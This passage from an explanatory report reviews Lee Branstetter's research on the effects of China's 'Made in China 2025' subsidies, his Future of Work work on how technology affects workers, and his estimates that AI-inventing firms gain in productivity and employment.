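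Four years is a short time for research to pay off, but Branstetter and Li still found no productivity gain when they extended the data to 2021, while the increase in R&D grew to about 0.8 percentage points of sales. However, companies largely stopped mentioning the plan once the trade war began in 2018, so the comparison group in later years may include firms that were quietly receiving support. When Branstetter and Li instead treated every firm in the ten target industries as supported, the results were broadly similar, except that the increase in innovation subsidies was no longer clear.

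*Research Policy* published a revised version in 2024. It adds a narrower group of firms that also reported government money connected with the plan, according to the Stanford University SCCEI summary *Has "Made in China 2025" Caused China's Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?* The conclusion stayed the same. Supported firms were larger and did more R&D from the start. The method corrects for this lead if it was constant, but not if it would have grown or shrunk without the support.

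### Evidence that some support works

Most Chinese companies, including Huawei, have no listed shares and so were outside both studies. Branstetter and colleagues cite an estimate that direct subsidies to all companies in 2017 were 3.6 times the amount that listed companies disclosed.

Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Gains from Targeting?*, used data that include unlisted manufacturers and found better results. They studied a programme that began in 2007 and offered cheap loans and interest rebates to firms importing advanced machinery that China could not yet make. They compared firms that had already been importing the kinds of machine it covered, which stood to gain most, with less exposed firms between 2002 and 2013. Supported firms borrowed more, paid interest rates about 0.9 percentage points lower, invested more, hired more people and earned higher profits. Private firms and firms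 that had been short of credit gained most.

This is good evidence that support can work when it removes a specific obstacle, in this case expensive credit. It doesn't contradict Branstetter and Li, because the programme was older, targeted products instead of firms, and reached companies that had more trouble borrowing than listed ones do. The recipients' gains also don't show that the programme was worth its cost.

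Research on smaller technology firms under "Made in China 2025" itself is less encouraging. In *When Industrial Policy Meets Comparative Advantage*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how well each firm's mix of capital and labour suited its region. Firms with a better fit normally patented more, but in the targeted industries this advantage disappeared in 2015 and 2016. The plan apparently weakened a market incentive to innovate, at least temporarily, although this doesn't show that innovation fell overall. Targeted firms also received more bank loans but no more direct subsidies, so a study of grants alone would have missed this support.

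Chinese industrial policy includes much more than grants and loans. Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, describe how Chinese governments also steer land, energy, data and raw materials to favoured firms, and match suppliers with buyers. They credit China with nurturing a range of competitive high-tech industries, but note weak demand at home and destructive competition between local governments. They do not test which policies caused the success.

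Electric vehicles are the obvious challenge to sceptics of Chinese industrial policy. China has become the world's largest producer of them, and its AI companies now compete closely with American ones. Branstetter and Li's estimates are averages across ten industries, so they could hide a big success in one. Their method would also miss benefits that reached both of the groups of firms they compared, such as cheaper batteries or a larger supply of engineers.

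An industry's success doesn't prove that subsidies made it efficient. Branstetter and colleagues cite research on Chinese shipbuilding in which subsidies greatly increased output and world market share but did little for innovation or long-term profits. Judging the policy on electric vehicles would require estimating how the industry would have developed without it and counting what the support cost.

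### The case against a subsidy race

Branstetter and Li argued in *The actual effect of China's "Made in China 2025" initiative may have been overestimated* (2023) that the plan had brought China few visible benefits while provoking tariffs and export controls that hurt its economy. They said other governments that mistook the plan for the source of China's growth might copy it, and that their trading partners would then feel obliged to respond. They compared the plan with the American and European CHIPS Acts, which subsidise semiconductor production, and warned of something like an arms race.

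Their evidence supports the first part of this argument better than the second. It gives developing countries a reason to doubt that subsidies will make their companies more productive. Western governments subsidise chips for other reasons, including secure supplies in a crisis, and a study of productivity can't show whether those aims are worth the money. Subsidised Chinese firms can also take business from foreign competitors without ever becoming more efficient, as the shipbuilding research suggests.

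## Technology, jobs and AI: the Future of Work Initiative and his public views

Most of Branstetter's research measures the effects of innovation on companies. Since at least 2017, he has also studied its effects on workers, mainly through the Future of Work Initiative at Carnegie Mellon's Block Center for Technology and Society.

The Block Center funds and carries out research on how new technology affects the economy and society, and develops policy proposals. According to its *About Us* page, it opened in 2019 with money from Keith Block, a Carnegie Mellon graduate and former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and his wife, Suzanne Kelley, an Oracle executive. *The Future of Work Initiative* lists the three tasks the centre gave the programme: to track how disruptive inventions affect the US labour market, to design policies that spread the benefits more widely, and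 to use advanced technology to help people whom technological change has left behind.

In October 2017, before the Block Center was founded, Branstetter was already director of a Center for the Future of Work at Carnegie Mellon, which seems to have been the forerunner of the Future of Work Initiative. He told Irish Tech News that he led the research team on several projects, raised money from science agencies and local foundations, and helped explain the work to the public.

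Branstetter probably gave up the directorship between 2023 and 2025, though it is unclear exactly when, or whether he did so formally. In April 2023 the ASU+GSV Summit, an education conference, still introduced him as the initiative's director. By December 2025 Carnegie Mellon's Institute for Strategy & Technology was using the phrase "has also served", which suggests that he had stepped down. The economist Michael Luca now directs the Block Center, and its staff list in *Our People* shows no separate head for the initiative. The centre now calls the future of work a "focus area", although an undated news item in its *Future of Work* refers to Branstetter as its faculty leader. He may have given up the role because the initiative no longer had a separate structure to direct.

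### Who loses from new technology

Branstetter argued in an interview with Irish Tech News that disruptive inventions raise productivity and growth for the country as a whole, but often hurt workers whose careers depend on the technology being replaced. Fonseca (2017) published the interview on 12 October as *Disruptive Innovations and the Future of Work, insights with Lee Branstetter*.

Branstetter also said that a generation of research in labour economics had found a "profound skill bias" in the technical progress of rich countries, meaning that it raised demand for skilled workers relative to less skilled ones. He blamed this bias for growing income inequality throughout the West, which he thought was already putting pressure on democracy.

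A standard textbook model shows how this works. The pay of skilled workers relative to less skilled ones is

log(wₛ/wᵤ) = ((σ − 1)/σ) · log(Aₛ/Aᵤ) − (1/σ) · log(Nₛ/Nᵤ)

Here w is pay, A is how productive the available technology makes each group, N is the number of workers in it, and σ measures how easily employers can replace one group with the other. Suppose σ is 2. If new technology doubles the relative productivity of skilled workers, their relative pay rises by about 41 percent. If the relative number of skilled workers also doubles, the increase disappears. Education can therefore offset skill bias, at least over a generation, but it does much less for a 55-year-old whose factory has just closed.

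The evidence that skilled workers' pay rose faster than other workers' in the late twentieth century is strong, but economists disagree about how much of the difference was due to technology. Weaker unions and competition from imports probably contributed too. Branstetter has studied how Chinese competition affected employment in Portugal.

Branstetter wanted policymakers to have more ways of helping people who lose out. He hoped to work with local governments and nonprofit organisations to test new policies in southwestern Pennsylvania, where the decline of traditional industries had caused obvious hardship. He was cautious about forecasts, naming only self-driving trucks as a near-term disruption and saying it was far less clear what else was coming.

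### Helping workers adapt

Researchers at the initiative have studied wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. A scheme that covered half the loss would pay $5,000 a year to a worker who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 job. Ordinary unemployment benefits stop when someone takes a new job, so they can discourage people from accepting lower pay. Brian Kovak, who is on the initiative's faculty and coauthored the Portuguese study with Branstetter, worked on a wage insurance paper with researchers at Berkeley and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The Block Center describes the results as promising.

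Branstetter's own projects have focused on training. He leads a National Science Foundation project on reskilling workers in an age of technological disruption, according to the NBER. His partners are Carolyn Rosé, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who studies how people learn and work together through conversation; David Deming, a Harvard economist; and James Winyard, who teaches computing at the Community College of Allegheny County in Pittsburgh.

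Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Associate (Part-Time)*, an undated job advertisement, describes related work by his team. The researchers planned to bring AI learning tools into community college courses on cybersecurity and information technology. They also planned to offer a cloud computing course in which students program together with help from automated tutors. Community colleges are a sensible place to try this because they teach many of the adults who need new skills and can't spend four years getting them. The team does not appear to have published results yet, so it is too early to tell whether students learn more or find better jobs.

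The Block Center also lists two undated talks by Branstetter, "Does Technology Kill Jobs?" and "Can AI Make Education Great Again?".

### Gig work and the productivity slowdown

In a 2022 brief for the Peterson Institute, *The online gig economy's impact is not as big as many thought*, Branstetter argued that online platforms had changed work less than many observers expected. When companies such as Uber grew quickly in the 2010s, many predicted that platforms would replace a large share of ordinary jobs with gigs that offered few benefits and little security. Survey evidence supports him. *Understanding the Online Platform Based "Gig" Workforce in the US* estimates that about 1.6 percent of American adults do online platform work as their main job, though more do some of it on the side.

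He was more hopeful about productivity. In 2017 he and the economist Daniel Sichel wrote *The Case for an American Productivity Revival*, also for the Peterson Institute. US productivity had grown slowly since the mid-2000s, and economists disagreed about whether it would recover. Small differences in the growth rate matter a great deal over time. Output per hour doubles in about 70 years at 1 percent annual growth, and in about 35 years at 2 percent.

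Branstetter's later work on AI gives one reason why new technology might take a long time to show up in national statistics. Many economists think AI is a general purpose technology, meaning it is useful in nearly every industry but needs further invention to fit each one. The usual comparison is electricity, where the basic inventions existed decades before most American factories made good use of them. A long surge in productivity followed.

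The comparison is reasonable but hard to disprove, because slow growth can always be explained by saying the gains have not arrived yet. Data on individual firms offer a better test. If AI is going to raise productivity, the companies that invent it should benefit first.

### Firms that invent AI

Branstetter and several colleagues have been running this test since at least 2020. *Quantifying the Impact of AI on Productivity and Labor Demand*, by Alderucci, Branstetter and colleagues, linked AI patents to the US Census Bureau's confidential records on the companies that owned them, which cover both private and listed companies.

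Finding the patents was difficult. The US patent office has a class for artificial intelligence, but a patent on using machine learning to steer a combine harvester may fall under farm machinery instead. Keyword searches also miss many patents, because applicants often avoid naming a specific technique that would narrow their claims.

The team therefore trained software to read the patents. They started with 330 AI patents identified by hand in an effort led by Dean Alderucci, an experienced patent lawyer. Through rounds of automatic sorting and human checking, they expanded this set to 2,000 examples, half of them about AI. They trained several classifiers on 80 percent of the examples and kept the rest for tuning and testing. Among patents from 1990 to 2018, the software found more than 52,000 AI patents under a strict definition and more than 140,000 under a looser one. An earlier study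 using patent classes and keywords had found fewer than 14,000 over a slightly shorter period.

Some of the additional patents may be wrongly labeled as AI. Half of the test examples were about AI, but only a small share of all patents are. A classifier that mislabels 1 percent of non-AI patents adds 10,000 false AI patents for every million of them. The team reduced this risk by checking patents by hand at different cut-offs, and the strict definition should produce fewer errors.

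In the 2020 draft, employment grew 25 percent faster and revenue 40 percent faster at firms with AI inventions than at comparison firms. The Block Center later described this as a finding about firms that used "even basic AI", but the study measured invention. Most firms that use AI have never patented any, and they might not grow in the same way.

Branstetter reported further results in an undated paper, apparently from the early 2020s, for the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment, a group of researchers who study technologies important to the US economy and national security. Branstetter, in *The Impact of AI Invention*, gave these estimates of the gains that follow AI invention:

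| Outcome at the inventing firm | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Output per employee | 15–27% |
| Value added | 10–23% |
| Total factor productivity | 6–8% |

Employment also rose. The team compared firms that had invented AI with firms that had not, and looked at how the same firm changed as it invented more. The second comparison accounts for permanent differences between firms, but not for other things that change over time. For example, a promising new business may lead a company to hire engineers, file AI patents and grow quickly. Branstetter acknowledged that he could not confirm that AI invention caused the gains.

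Higher employment at these firms also doesn't mean that AI creates jobs overall. A firm that invents AI technology may take customers from competitors, which then lay people off. It may also sell its invention to companies that use it to replace workers.

In 2020 the team found that AI invention appeared to widen pay gaps within firms. A later version, *Quantifying the Impact of AI on Productivity and Labor Demand* (Alderucci, Baviskar and colleagues, about 2024), still found growth in employment and output per worker but less evidence of wider inequality. Together, these results give only weak support for extending Branstetter's 2017 account of skill bias to AI.

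Both drafts analyse patents granted before chatbots became popular, so they provide little direct evidence about generative AI. The later one cites experiments in which generative AI made workers more productive, with the caveat that the results may not apply to other kinds of work. It also notes that even ChatGPT takes some time and thought to use well. Branstetter appears to have published little else on generative AI, and his views may have changed since 2024.

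Many companies also develop AI without patenting it. To include them, the team is identifying leading AI scientists and following their former doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers into industry. The team plans to test whether productivity rises at firms that hire enough of them. This should capture more of the recent AI work, although successful firms can also afford to hire more experts.

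Other researchers have found similar patterns. *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, finds that firms with AI patents grow faster than firms with other kinds of patent. This makes it less likely that Branstetter's team only observed the usual success of inventive companies. According to ITIF, a Washington think tank, Tania Babina and colleagues reported in August 2026 that, among companies that hired AI workers, those that increased their AI workforce more between 2018 and 2024 had faster productivity growth. Babina's earlier work had not found a robust effect on productivity.

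In his paper for the network, Branstetter used his results to recommend that the federal government keep funding basic AI research, support graduate education in the field, let more foreign graduates of American AI programmes work in the country, and make sure that safety regulations do not impede AI innovation. The advice on foreign graduates fits his earlier finding that American companies benefited from hiring software engineers from abroad. The advice on regulation has less support, because the study does not compare firms under different rules. He did not specify which regulations concerned him or discuss how large the risks from AI might be.

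His two forecasts from 2017 have come partly true. The developer Aurora began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025, about eight years after he forecast that self-driving trucks would arrive "relatively soon". US productivity growth has risen in recent years, as he and Sichel hoped, but the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, attribute most of the increase to changes that came before generative AI. They found small and mixed effects of AI on the labour market so far, with some signs of an impact on people early in their careers. They expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, but think most of the change is still to come.
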